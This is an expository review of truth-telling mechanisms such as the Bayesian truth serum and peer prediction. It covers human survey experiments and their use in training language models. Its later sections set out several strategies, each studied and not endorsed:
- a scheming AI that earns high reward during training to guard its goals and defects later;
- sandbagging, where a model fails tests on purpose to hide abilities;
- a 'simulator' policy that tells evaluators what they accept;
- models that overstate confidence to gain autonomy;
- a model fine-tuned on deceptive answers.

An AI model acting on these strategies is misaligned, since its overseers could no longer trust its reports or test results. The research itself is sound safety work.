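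John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about their own research misconduct. They could not pay anonymous respondents, so they donated to charities on the respondents' behalf. Psychologists admitted more when promised that truthful answers would increase the donation, especially to practices they considered hard to defend. Few people would confess to misconduct they had not committed, so the extra admissions were probably honest. In 2014, Loughran and colleagues likewise found that people promised a reward for truthful answers reported more willingness to commit offences such as drunk driving.

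*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the promise on almost 4,000 online workers. Each worker flipped a coin five times and earned a cent for every "heads" they reported. Nobody could check the flips, but honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Workers without the promise reported 43% tails and those with it reported 47%, so the promise removed just over half of the bias.

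The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) seems to matter less when people have no reason to lie. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, found that BTS had no effect on answers to questions about health and happiness. When an answer was already selected, however, people often left it unchanged, and BTS reduced this tendency in the questions about well-being.

### Does the score matter, or only the promise?

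A participant who believes the promise may answer honestly even if the researcher ignores the formula and draws the winners by lot. Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Vera Rasocha raised this objection in 2021. Lehmann agrees and calls the approach the "intimidation method". He compares it to the bogus pipeline, in which psychologists connect people to a machine and falsely tell them it detects lies.

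The improvement in the coin experiment more likely came from workers believing the promise than from the score itself. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands tails half the time, so a worker learns nothing about other people's flips from her own. If all the workers are honest and forecast 50% tails, both answers score ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The score then gives her no reason to be honest, and she earns an extra cent for saying "heads".

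Frank and colleagues also had people roll dice and paid them more for higher numbers. One group had only the promise, while another also saw the current BTS score next to each possible answer. Both groups reported more honestly than people without the promise. The group that saw the scores came closest to honest reporting, but it did not differ significantly from the group with only the promise.

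In Weaver and Prelec's vote on the $4 donation, people even moved away from the answer that scored better. Fewer people voted to donate with the promise than in the ordinary hypothetical vote, although a vote to donate scored 0.35 and a vote against scored −0.10. This doesn't contradict the theory, under which an honest person can expect a good score but may still get a bad one. But most of these people had never seen a BTS score when they voted, so they could only have been responding to what the researchers told them.

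The promise that honesty will be rewarded may not be true. Honesty is the best strategy under BTS only if the other participants are honest, which a researcher can't guarantee. Weaver and Prelec calculated what the scores would have been for people who earned 10 cents per item and had not been given the promise. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, and denying it would have scored 0.08, so the formula would have rewarded lying. Among people who had been given the promise, a false claim scored −0.99 or −0.93, depending on whether they also earned the 10 cents. If enough people believe the promise, they answer honestly, which makes it true.

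Lehmann finds the same difficulty in the survey of psychologists. It asked respondents how many of those guilty of misconduct would admit to it, so the researchers evidently expected some lies even though they promised to reward honesty. He worries that participants who discover such promises are unreliable will stop trusting experimenters' instructions.

Many of these experiments also changed the payments. In Prelec's proof, people try to maximize their average score, but several experiments paid a fixed bonus to the third of people with the highest scores. Suppose one answer is certain to score 0.3, while another scores 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The first has the higher average, but if winning the bonus takes a score above 0.5, only the second can win it.

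Two more recent studies tried to find out which part of the procedure affects answers, or whether any part does. In Schoenegger (2021), *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, people who received the BTS instructions answered four of seven questions differently from people on a flat fee. But they also had a chance to earn more money and had to forecast other people's answers. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked the same questions again and divided 706 British participants into four groups:

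- One group received a flat fee.
- Another could also win £1 for answers of high "quality".
- A third forecast other people's answers while giving their own, but had no bonus.
- The last had the full BTS procedure, including the promise.

The BTS group did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group on any of the seven questions. On one question, the p-value was 0.007006, just above the significance threshold of 0.007. Schoenegger and Verheyen regard the result as a failed replication, but they don't rule out effects too small for their sample to detect.

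The questions included whether torture is ever permissible and whether people choose freely when someone nudges them. Participants had little reason to lie about these, so there may have been few lies for BTS to prevent. Since nobody knows how people would answer if they were all honest, even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown which was more honest.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, used statements that people might be ashamed to agree with. Their 877 participants answered in two sessions at least two days apart. Some were paid a flat fee, while others were given the BTS promise and could earn a bonus for each session. People given the promise admitted to fewer undesirable attitudes, the opposite of what Neville and Williams expected. To build trust, they paid some of the BTS participants their first bonus before the second session, but this didn't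 significantly change the result.

Neville and Williams conclude that psychologists have good reason to doubt that BTS stops people from giving answers that make them look good. Their result conflicts with the survey of psychologists, where the promise increased admissions. But a lower rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean more lying. If 10% of people really agree with a statement and careless respondents tick "agree" half the time, getting everyone to read carefully lowers agreement. Their survey had no questions to catch careless respondents, because Neville and Williams wanted BTS to correct carelessness too. People may also have tried to look better once they read that an algorithm would judge their answers.

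The best evidence that people can respond to the score itself comes from two other experiments by Weaver and Prelec. In one, students answered questions about 60 items and saw after each item how much they would have earned by claiming to recognise it and by denying it. Among students who had the promise and also earned 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points during the survey. This suggests they learned from the payments, although they had the promise as well.

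In the other experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the promise and told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for honesty or for forecasts. Over the whole survey, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for students on a flat fee and 13% for students with the promise. But they improved as they went along, and in the last quarter they made fewer false claims than either other group, though only the difference from the flat-fee group was statistically significant. They claimed real items about as often at the end as at the beginning, so they had not simply learned to deny everything.

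These 27 people were therefore learning from payments alone. But Weaver and Prelec had taken the scores from the earlier students, who had been given the promise and were mostly honest. The experiment shows that people can learn to be honest when the scores already reward honesty, but a new group might not become honest without the promise, because its early lies could make lying pay. People also need many similar questions to learn this way, so it can't help with a single vote or confession.

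In his 2024 review, Lehmann concludes that the promise makes answers slightly but reliably more accurate. He considers the evidence for the mechanisms themselves too weak to recommend them for use in science, policy or business. The later result from Neville and Williams weakens the case that the improvement is reliable.

### Experiments that show participants the payoffs

Researchers have tested only a few of the mechanisms in Lehmann's review on people whose pay depended on the mechanism. Designers often use old forecasts instead and check whether their mechanism gives high scores to the forecasters who turned out to be accurate. Such a test can show that a mechanism scores honest people fairly. Lehmann objects that it can't show whether the mechanism's incentives make people honest, because the forecasters were working for a different reward.

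In 2014, Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams tested peer prediction with online workers. In each round, a player received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. There were only four possible results, so the experimenters could show players what each would pay. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honesty, as buyers can do by all saying "positive" about every product. Players who got a flat fee reported their signals honestly more often than those paid by peer prediction, even though the fee gave them no reason to.

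Peer prediction therefore did worse than paying people a flat fee whatever they said. Lehmann points out that the game made coordination unusually easy, because people played many rounds and could see what worked. Honesty also took no effort, since each player only had to repeat a signal. A flat fee does well in such a game but gives people no reason to do research before they answer.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested whether people would make that effort in a version of the Bayesian market, where people trade an asset whose value depends on everyone's answers. Participants had to guess which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen. Both contained blue and yellow marbles, and participants had some information about the numbers of each colour. They could improve their guess by drawing marbles from the chosen box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task.

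One group was paid a flat fee, another traded in the market, and a third bet on which box was right. The experimenters explained the payoffs in full but didn't say that honesty was best. People in the betting group did the most extra tasks, followed by those in the market group and then the flat-fee group. Lehmann worked out from the published results that people who did more of these tasks also guessed more accurately.

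The experiment shows that payments based only on other people's answers can get people to look for information. It is also the clearest case of people responding to such a mechanism rather than to a promise. But the experimenters gave everyone the same facts about the boxes, so a common prior was much more likely than in an ordinary survey.

In 2021, Karger and colleagues studied *reciprocal scoring*, a method for scoring forecasts that nobody can check for years, if ever. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. If a forecaster thinks the other group's median will be close to the truth, her best strategy is to help her own group get close to it too.

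Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. Some received a flat fee, some earned money for accuracy once the outcomes were known, and others earned money for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records. The experimenters explained the payments with examples rather than formulas. People paid to predict the superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with a flat fee and almost as accurate as those paid for accuracy. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the people paid for accuracy.

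This is encouraging, but it wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters earned money for accuracy. Participants could reasonably assume that predicting them meant predicting the truth. Two ordinary groups that must predict each other might instead settle on an obvious answer and, as under output agreement, leave out what only one expert knows. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. Their estimates were similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

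Explaining the payoffs is harder when they depend on an additional question. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) used choice-matching in a field study about a public good. According to Lehmann, a 2022 version of the work asked Warsaw residents how much they would pay for new solar panels. Residents also chose how much of 1,000 zloty should go to reforestation. The actual donation depended on their own choice and on the choices of people who would pay similar amounts for the panels.

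Choice-matching works only if people expect those who value the panels more to give more to reforestation. Only 54% expected this, and 25% expected the opposite. Residents could also state a low value for the panels and still give the full sum to reforestation. They stated higher values with choice-matching than without it, but we can't tell whether those values were more honest because nobody knows what the panels were worth to them. Residents also said they understood the survey less well when it used choice-matching.

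In two other studies, researchers told participants only the basic features of the *peer truth serum*, a relative of peer prediction that uses several questions. Radanovic and colleagues used it with students grading each other's work, and Timko and colleagues used it with online workers answering questions about themselves. Both studies found small but significant improvements in the quality of the answers. The researchers checked participants' comprehension, but Lehmann is not convinced that the participants understood the mechanism itself.

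### Telling honesty, effort and understanding apart

A claim to recognise an invented name is certainly false, but it is not always a lie. In Weaver and Prelec's survey of 60 items, 54% of the students who received BTS payments and no extra reward for claiming recognition said they recognised "interjunction", which resembles the real word "interjection", and 43% said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, an invented sequel to two real films. Weaver and Prelec think that many of these students sincerely believed the items were real, which would make their claims mistakes rather than lies.

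Haste can also produce false claims. In the first experiment, people with the promise spent 7 minutes and 23 seconds on the survey, almost a minute longer than the others. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from more careful reading rather than fewer deliberate lies.

Coin flips largely avoid this problem, because people know what they flipped. But they show only how much a whole group lied, since an honest person may get five heads in a row. Researchers can also learn something about individuals from a long list of invented names. In the survey of 60 items, students with higher total BTS scores tended to make fewer false claims, with a correlation of −0.60.

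To show that payment makes answers more accurate, an experiment also needs participants who can find out something relevant. In 2020, Mandal and colleagues compared several versions of peer prediction in a forecasting experiment and found no significant difference in accuracy, but participants in every group did worse than random guessing. People who know nothing useful about a question and can't learn anything about it will forecast poorly even with a perfect incentive to be honest.

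Similar results under two payment rules may also mean that participants didn't notice the difference. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing some draws. In one market, the asset's final value depended on the true share. In the other, it depended only on the last price, which the traders themselves set. The two markets were equally accurate, which would be surprising if the traders understood the rules. But many failed a comprehension test, and those in the second market may have thought they were trading on the true share.

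A better explanation of a mechanism won't necessarily make people more honest, since Danz and colleagues found that people misreported probabilities more often when they could see the exact incentives. Lehmann suggests giving two groups different but equally correct explanations of the same mechanism. The payments are identical, so if the groups answer differently, the wording has changed their behaviour. He also suggests asking people a question under the mechanism and then offering them a bet on the same question, where the experimenter can check the outcome. Someone who says "yes" and then bets on "no" probably wasn't honest the first time.

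## Do the guarantees survive when the reward trains the agent?

A survey respondent who can earn $25 for honest answers wants money just as much after the survey as before it. The proofs for auctions and scoring rules depend on participants' wants staying fixed in this way. In the second-price auction, we compared a bid of v with every other bid and valued each result by the same v. With the quadratic score, we varied the report q while holding fixed the forecaster's belief p and her wish for a higher average payment. If taking part could change what a participant wants, we could not use these comparisons to predict what she will do next.

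When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answers become more likely. Developers call the score a reward, but it can work in two different ways:

- As a *payment*, the reward is something that the model already wants, or that affects what it wants, and the model chooses its answers accordingly.
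- As a *selection pressure*, the reward determines which policy exists after training. (A *policy* is a rule that gives an answer to every question.) A breeder who keeps only the calmest dogs ends up with calm dogs, although no dog was calm in order to be kept.

In the earlier example of a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, honesty earns 0.04 more on average under the quadratic score than reporting 0.9. An agent that wants the score and can calculate this reports 0.7 immediately. Under selection, suppose that each forecast multiplies a policy's weight by e raised to the power of its reward. The odds of the honest policy against the one that reports 0.9 then grow by about 4% per forecast, from even to about 55 to 1 after 100 forecasts. Selection therefore also favours honesty here, but only gradually, and only if an honest policy occurs in training.

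### An agent that wants to keep its goals

UK AISI's research agenda notes that an AI aware of its training may want to avoid being modified. This gives the AI an unusual incentive to earn a high reward, because a high score lets it stay as it is. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the underlying assumption the *goal-guarding hypothesis*: a model's goals will end up closer to the ones it wants to keep if it seeks high reward during training than if it doesn't.

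A model might want to reach B while its developers train it to reach A. If it goes to B during training, they modify it to go to A from then on, but if it goes to A, they leave it alone and it can go to B later. With one training episode and 100 later ones, the model reaches B once if it goes there during training and 100 times if it waits.

A proper scoring rule could lead such a model to forecast honestly during training, since honest forecasts score best, but the model might stop once it believed that training was over. This strategy depends on high reward protecting the model's goals, which is uncertain because training may change them anyway. *Scheming AIs* says the hypothesis can be tested empirically.

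Selection can produce the same behaviour without any planning. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the policies that survive include those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

### Agents with unknown goals and abilities

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat reward as a payment. In their model, an AI has a utility function u that the designer doesn't know. The designer adds a reward r, and the AI maximises u + r. The reward doesn't change u. They compare this approach with auction theory, which predicts bids without explaining how a brain produces them. For their purposes, an AI's "preferences" can be just a compact description of its stable choices.

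In this model, an AI's type includes what it wants, what it can do and what it can find out. It can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't pass a test that requires an ability it lacks. It also acts after it reports, so the mechanism has to make it both honest and obedient. Otherwise, an AI might pretend that it can't write harmful software, get looser restrictions, and then write some.

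Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. In their direct mechanism, the AI reports its type honestly and follows the plan it receives. The usual argument with a mediator works only if an AI that lies about its type could also have imitated the type it claims to be in the original mechanism. That condition holds here because an AI can claim to be another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can. A "report" can therefore be a test result, an interview or a record of past behaviour.

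In one application, the AI's bias depends on its ability, and the designer decides how much freedom to give it after testing it. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew everything. Capable AIs have a reason to show their ability because it earns them more freedom, and less capable ones can't copy them. If more capable AIs are more biased, they would hide any ability that led to tighter limits, so testing doesn't help and the designer can do no better than give every AI the same permissions.

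### Scoring agents against each other

Bergemann and colleagues use peer prediction when there are several agents. In their example, a state is equally likely to be 1 or 0. In state 1, both agents observe "high". In state 0, one agent chosen at random observes "low" and the other observes "high". The designer wants both to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1, which earns it one point. The designer plans to prescribe action 1 only if both report "high", so an agent that observes "low" has an incentive to lie.

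An agent that observes "high" thinks the other did too with probability 2/3. An agent that observes "low" is certain that the other observed "high". The designer turns each report into the matching forecast and scores it against the other agent's report, using a version of the quadratic score:

| Report | Other reports "high" | Other reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

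After observing "high", an agent expects a score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. After observing "low", it expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. The designer also subtracts a point when she prescribes action 1, to cancel the agents' preference for it, and gives an infinitely negative reward for disobedience. An agent's report then affects its reward only through the score, so honesty is an equilibrium and the designer always gets the action she wants.

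The idea comes from auction theory. In Myerson's example, the seller made anyone who reported a low value accept a bet on the other bidder's report. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out exactly when a seller can design such bets to earn as much as if she knew every bidder's value. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that this result fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability. For instance, a bidder who can't pay a $30 loss can't accept the bet in Myerson's example.

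Limited liability need not be an obstacle with AI agents, because a reward is a number in a training program and the designer can make it as large as she likes without spending money. Bergemann and colleagues use this to prove that a large enough multiple of the score can implement any plan the agents can carry out, if different types have different beliefs about the other agents.

The multiple can be very large if the beliefs are similar. Suppose the other agent has two possible types, and two types of agent assign them probabilities that differ by d. Lying then lowers the expected score by 2d² before scaling. In the example d is 1/3, so the reduction is 2/9. If d were 0.01, the reduction would be 0.0002, and the designer would have to multiply the score by more than 5,000 to outweigh a one-point gain from lying.

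If two types have identical beliefs, no multiple is large enough. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) showed that Cremer and McLean's result can break down when people's beliefs about others don't reveal their own preferences. Two AI models could expect exactly the same answers from a third model while one wants to help its users and the other wants to mislead them, so a score based on the third model's answers can't be used to distinguish them.

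The designer also has to know what each type believes about the other agents. Qiu and colleagues avoid this requirement by having another language model supply the forecasts. The designer must also commit to her rewards in advance. Suppose a developer promises generous treatment to a model that reveals a bias, but would rather retrain it once she knows about the bias. A model that expects this has an incentive not to reveal it. Bergemann and colleagues leave the case of a designer who changes the mechanism after seeing the agents' behaviour to future work.

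Honest reporting is also only one of the equilibria. In the example, one agent can always report "low" while the other always reports "high". The first gets 1 and would get 7/9 if it switched, and the second gets 1/9 and would get −1 if it switched. Neither gains by switching, so both always take action 0, which is right only half the time.

The example also shows that a reward can give agents a reason to lie by changing their preferences. Suppose training reduces the value of action 1 to an agent from 1 point to 0.4, but the designer still subtracts a whole point for it. An agent that observes "high" and reports it has to take action 1 two-thirds of the time, losing a net 0.6 points each time. Its expected total falls from 0.56 to 0.16, while reporting "low" still earns 0.33, so it now does better by lying, even though training weakened a preference the designer didn't want. Doubling the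 score would have kept the agent honest, but the designer would have to know roughly how much its preferences might change.

### Two policies with the same reward

If we treat reward as a way of selecting policies, incentive compatibility still guarantees that an honest policy earns at least as much reward as any other, given how the evaluator or the other agents behave. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, that no other policy earns the same reward, or that the policy will stay honest on questions that nobody scores.

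Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer programs work, and an engineer scores its answers. One possible policy, the *reporter*, says what the model believes. Another, the *simulator*, says what the engineer will accept. Suppose also that the model can always tell whether a program works and can predict the engineer's verdict. For each 1,000 programs, the two policies then compare as follows:

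| Situation | Reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training, engineer always right | 1,000 points | 1,000 points |
| Training, engineer misses 20 bugs | 980 points | 1,000 points |
| After training, engineer would miss 100 bugs | 1,000 honest answers | 900 honest answers |

In the first row, honesty and simulation are both optimal. Under the selection rule from the rain example, training never changes the odds between the two policies. In the second row, the odds shift by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, in favour of the simulator. The engineer's mistakes would also lead a paid human to give the answers the engineer accepts. But the tie in the first row matters more in training than in an auction. The auctioneer only needs an honest bid in the current auction, whereas the developers also want honest answers to later questions, including those the engineer can't judge.

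Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this difference precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A bidder in a Vickrey auction reveals his value because he will receive the object if he wins. A deployed language model usually receives no reward for a particular answer, so its honesty has to come from how training shaped it. *Latent* knowledge here means knowledge of facts that the questioners can't observe.

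Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. They call a model *robustly capable* if it performs as well as possible whenever circumstances change, as measured by the training reward. They prove two results about the simulator:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model is a simulator.
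- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may produce a simulator. This assumes that the training method has no preference between models that are robustly capable in the training circumstances.

The second result rules out certainty that training will produce honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. A training method might favour the reporter, perhaps because saying what one believes is simpler than also modelling an engineer. The result also doesn't cover methods that reward the model based on its internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for research.

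The proofs also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. The first result further requires that the model's answer affect only its reward. The evaluator's mistakes do less harm when the model can't predict them, because it may then still do best by reporting its beliefs.

A reply to the LessWrong post *alignment as equilibrium design* reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. The post approaches alignment through incentives and correction, as economists approach human behaviour. The reply points out that anyone who wants good behaviour they cannot check has to think about how a model generalises, or about its "moral character".

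### Whether learning leads to honesty

Researchers can sometimes prove what behavior learning will lead to. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied two agents who report on a long series of tasks under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with each agent penalized for matching the other's report on the previous task. In every round, each agent chooses whether to tell the truth, swap the two answers, always say "positive" or always say "negative".

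Feng and colleagues first considered agents with *no regret*, meaning that in the long run none of the four strategies would have earned them noticeably more on average. This is a common standard for successful learning, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Under any mechanism that bases each payment on a fixed number of recent reports, two agents can meet it while ignoring what they observe and giving answers from a prearranged list.

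They then considered agents that choose strategies according to how much each would have earned so far. Always saying "positive" gains a point when the other agent switches from "negative" to "positive" and loses one when that agent switches back, so its total never goes above 1 or below −1. The total for telling the truth is always the negative of the total for swapping the answers.

Suppose both agents observe "positive" on 40% of tasks and "negative" on 30%. On the remaining 30% they observe different things, with each agent seeing "positive" half the time. If both are honest, or both swap, each gains 0.195 points per task on average. If one is honest and the other swaps, each loses 0.195 points per task on average until one of them changes strategy. Once both have used the same strategy for a while, its growing lead makes them more likely to keep using it. Feng and colleagues proved that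 such agents eventually both tell the truth or both swap. The rewards are the same either way, so luck in the early rounds decides which outcome they reach.

The theorem requires two possible answers and tasks that are alike and independent. Each kind of agreement must also be more common than each kind of disagreement. The earlier product example doesn't meet the last condition, because two buyers both have negative experiences 16.25% of the time, while each kind of disagreement occurs 18.75% of the time. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict what those buyers would learn, even though honesty is an equilibrium for them.

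Feng and colleagues added another condition after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the original proof. An agent's chance of trying anything other than the leading strategy must fall quickly enough as that strategy's lead grows. Without this condition, the chance still tends to zero, but the agents might never stop occasionally trying other strategies. Their simulations don't confirm the theorem, because the simulated observations broke the condition on agreement and the measure of convergence also counted pairs that settled on uninformative answers.

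These agents compare four complete strategies and know what each would have earned, while reinforcement learning usually scores only the answers that a language model gave. The model's possible policies also include simulators and many others.

### When confidence earns autonomy

Developers can also destroy the incentive for honesty by using a model's reports, as when an AI agent may act alone if it states high enough confidence. Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't fully achieve all three of the following when some tasks are beyond its reliable competence:

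- *Helpfulness*: it chooses the most useful action.
- *Calibration*: its stated confidence equals its real chance of success.
- *Autonomy*: it acts without asking for approval.

An agent can achieve any two of helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. A helpful and calibrated agent has to ask permission for difficult tasks. A helpful and autonomous agent has to overstate its confidence. A calibrated and autonomous agent has to avoid difficult tasks and choose safer, less useful actions.

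The agent doesn't need to want autonomy for this to happen. Take the earlier example, in which stating at least 0.9 earns 4 points and the scoring rule subtracts 100 times the squared error, and suppose that the real chance of success is 0.8. If the agent produces several answers with different stated confidences and a program keeps the best, the average rewards are as follows:

| Stated confidence | Calibration penalty | Reward for autonomy | Total |
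|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

The program keeps the exaggerated answer. Lovén and colleagues ran this type of experiment in 540 configurations and found the inflation they had predicted. They confirmed it in two more families of language models, although their counting method overstated some of the effects.

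Making the chance of approval rise smoothly with stated confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still gains more than it loses by exaggerating slightly. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of policies under the quadratic score, training always rewards some departure from the calibrated report. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a sharp threshold is the supervisor's best rule, so a gentler one would give her less of what she wants.

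The conflict disappears if the agent isn't rewarded for autonomy. For example, a developer could have one model estimate the chance of success and another carry out the task, and reward the first only for accuracy. Lovén and colleagues list this separation of roles and commitment among their remedies. Both preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy.

### Paying the people who judge the answers

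The people whose judgements train language models are in the same position as participants in classical mechanism design, because they work for pay and the pay doesn't change their preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, these labellers compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Labellers who earn a flat fee for each comparison have no financial reason to read the answers carefully.

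In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan modelled this as a problem of both effort and honesty in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. They want a payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium, prevents labellers from settling on uninformed answers and rewards effort. They proposed a method called *Acyclic Peer Agreement* and hoped to prove that it had these properties, but had not yet done so.

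Peer prediction has the same weakness here as in peer grading. If all the labellers choose the longer answer, they can earn more by agreeing than they would by reading carefully, so a developer may need a trusted person to check some of the comparisons.

Honest labellers still report only what they believe. If they all overlook the same kind of bug, the reward model learns to overlook it too, and the simulator gets a higher reward than the reporter.

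## What have experiments with language models found?

In auction experiments, researchers gave language models a goal in a prompt, and the models had to work out the best bid. Other researchers have applied truth-telling mechanisms to the models' own answers, either to reward models during training or to decide which of several models to believe.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

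In a talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce their method with a geometry puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and the audience is asked how many times it turns. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. People who know more can therefore predict the answers of people who know less, but not the other way round.

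Qiu and colleagues adapt the mechanism of Schoenebeck and Yu, in which an expert forecasts one person's report before and after seeing another's. A small language model serves as the expert. Its prompt shows how two larger models answered three earlier questions, followed by a new question. Qiu and colleagues record the log-probability it assigns to the second model's answer, once with the first model's answer in the prompt and once without. The difference is the first model's score, which they add up over all the models in the group.

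In one example, three models called Eve, Ruth and Grace answered a legal question about when the "best evidence rule" does not apply. Eve's answer involved a specialist in mind-reading. The small model gave another model's answer a log-probability of −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve lost 16.4 points. Over the whole group, Ruth scored 34.9, Grace 33.8 and Eve −16.7.

When the models share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, as in the original mechanism, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average payoff. Qiu and colleagues also prove that when models have different priors, a model can expect to gain at most a small amount by lying, provided there are enough participants and experts from the same population.

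### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal by trying to repair a model they had fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For the repair, they used 37,079 questions from standard tests in 85 subjects, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. Four copies of Llama answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and a model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers.

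They then made 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. Before any of this, Llama answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. The results depended on how long the deceptive training had lasted:

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Best accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
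|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.9% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

For comparison, they ranked the answers by asking a model to rate each one from 1 to 10. Peer prediction led to a better repair than ratings from either the same small model or one about 50 times larger.

Here the scores only determined which answers the damaged model learned to imitate, so the reward worked as a selection pressure and not as a payment. Three of the four copies were honest, which meant the scores mainly had to pick out the fourth copy's answers. Qiu and colleagues see the result as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure, but this was a mild test because the models wrote all the answers before the repair began. The model in training could not keep trying new answers to find ones that fooled the scorer.

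Training an undamaged Llama on the same kind of reward hardly changed it. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo some deliberate damage, but not that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

The deception was also artificial, because the deceptive copy had instructions to write false but convincing answers, and a further step removed any passages that gave the falsehood away. To test whether the score could recognise more natural deception, Qiu and colleagues included MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results followed a similar pattern, but the researchers only evaluated MisleadLM and did not try to retrain it.

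### Weak models that score strong ones

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores identified answers from deceptive models. A model that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer.

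They explain this with a juror who hears from an informant and then has to predict what a defendant will say. A juror as capable as the defendant can mostly work out the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A much weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest information helps her more and false information misleads her more. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false information.

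The pattern is not entirely regular, however. In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive version of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Scoring model | Parameters | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 74.1% |
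| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 80.3% |
| SmolLM-360M | 0.36 billion | 78.5% |

The two smallest scorers did best, but the 3-billion-parameter scorer did worse than chance. The largest scorer was right 80.6% of the time when it scored a model about a fifth of its size. A large difference in size between the scorer and the model it scores seems to help, but some pairs work well without one, so a developer would have to test a scorer before relying on it.

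Scores are less informative about whether an answer is correct. With a scorer of half a billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for peer prediction and −0.02 for direct ratings. With 7 billion parameters, it was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for direct ratings. A developer with a strong judge would therefore do better to use its direct ratings, while one with only weak judges might prefer peer prediction.

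The relationship between a model's score and its accuracy also depends on the subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results within each subject, the correlation between the two was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Their method works best on questions that call for reasoning. They suspect that models' expectations of each other differ less in scientific subjects, which would bring the models closer to a common prior.

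### When honest models are not the majority

The theorems cover whether one model can gain by lying while the others are honest, but not what happens when several models lie together. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models among four participants. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones if one participant was deceptive, but lower if two or three were.

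A scorer with 360 million parameters did better. Honest models still scored higher when two of the four models were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

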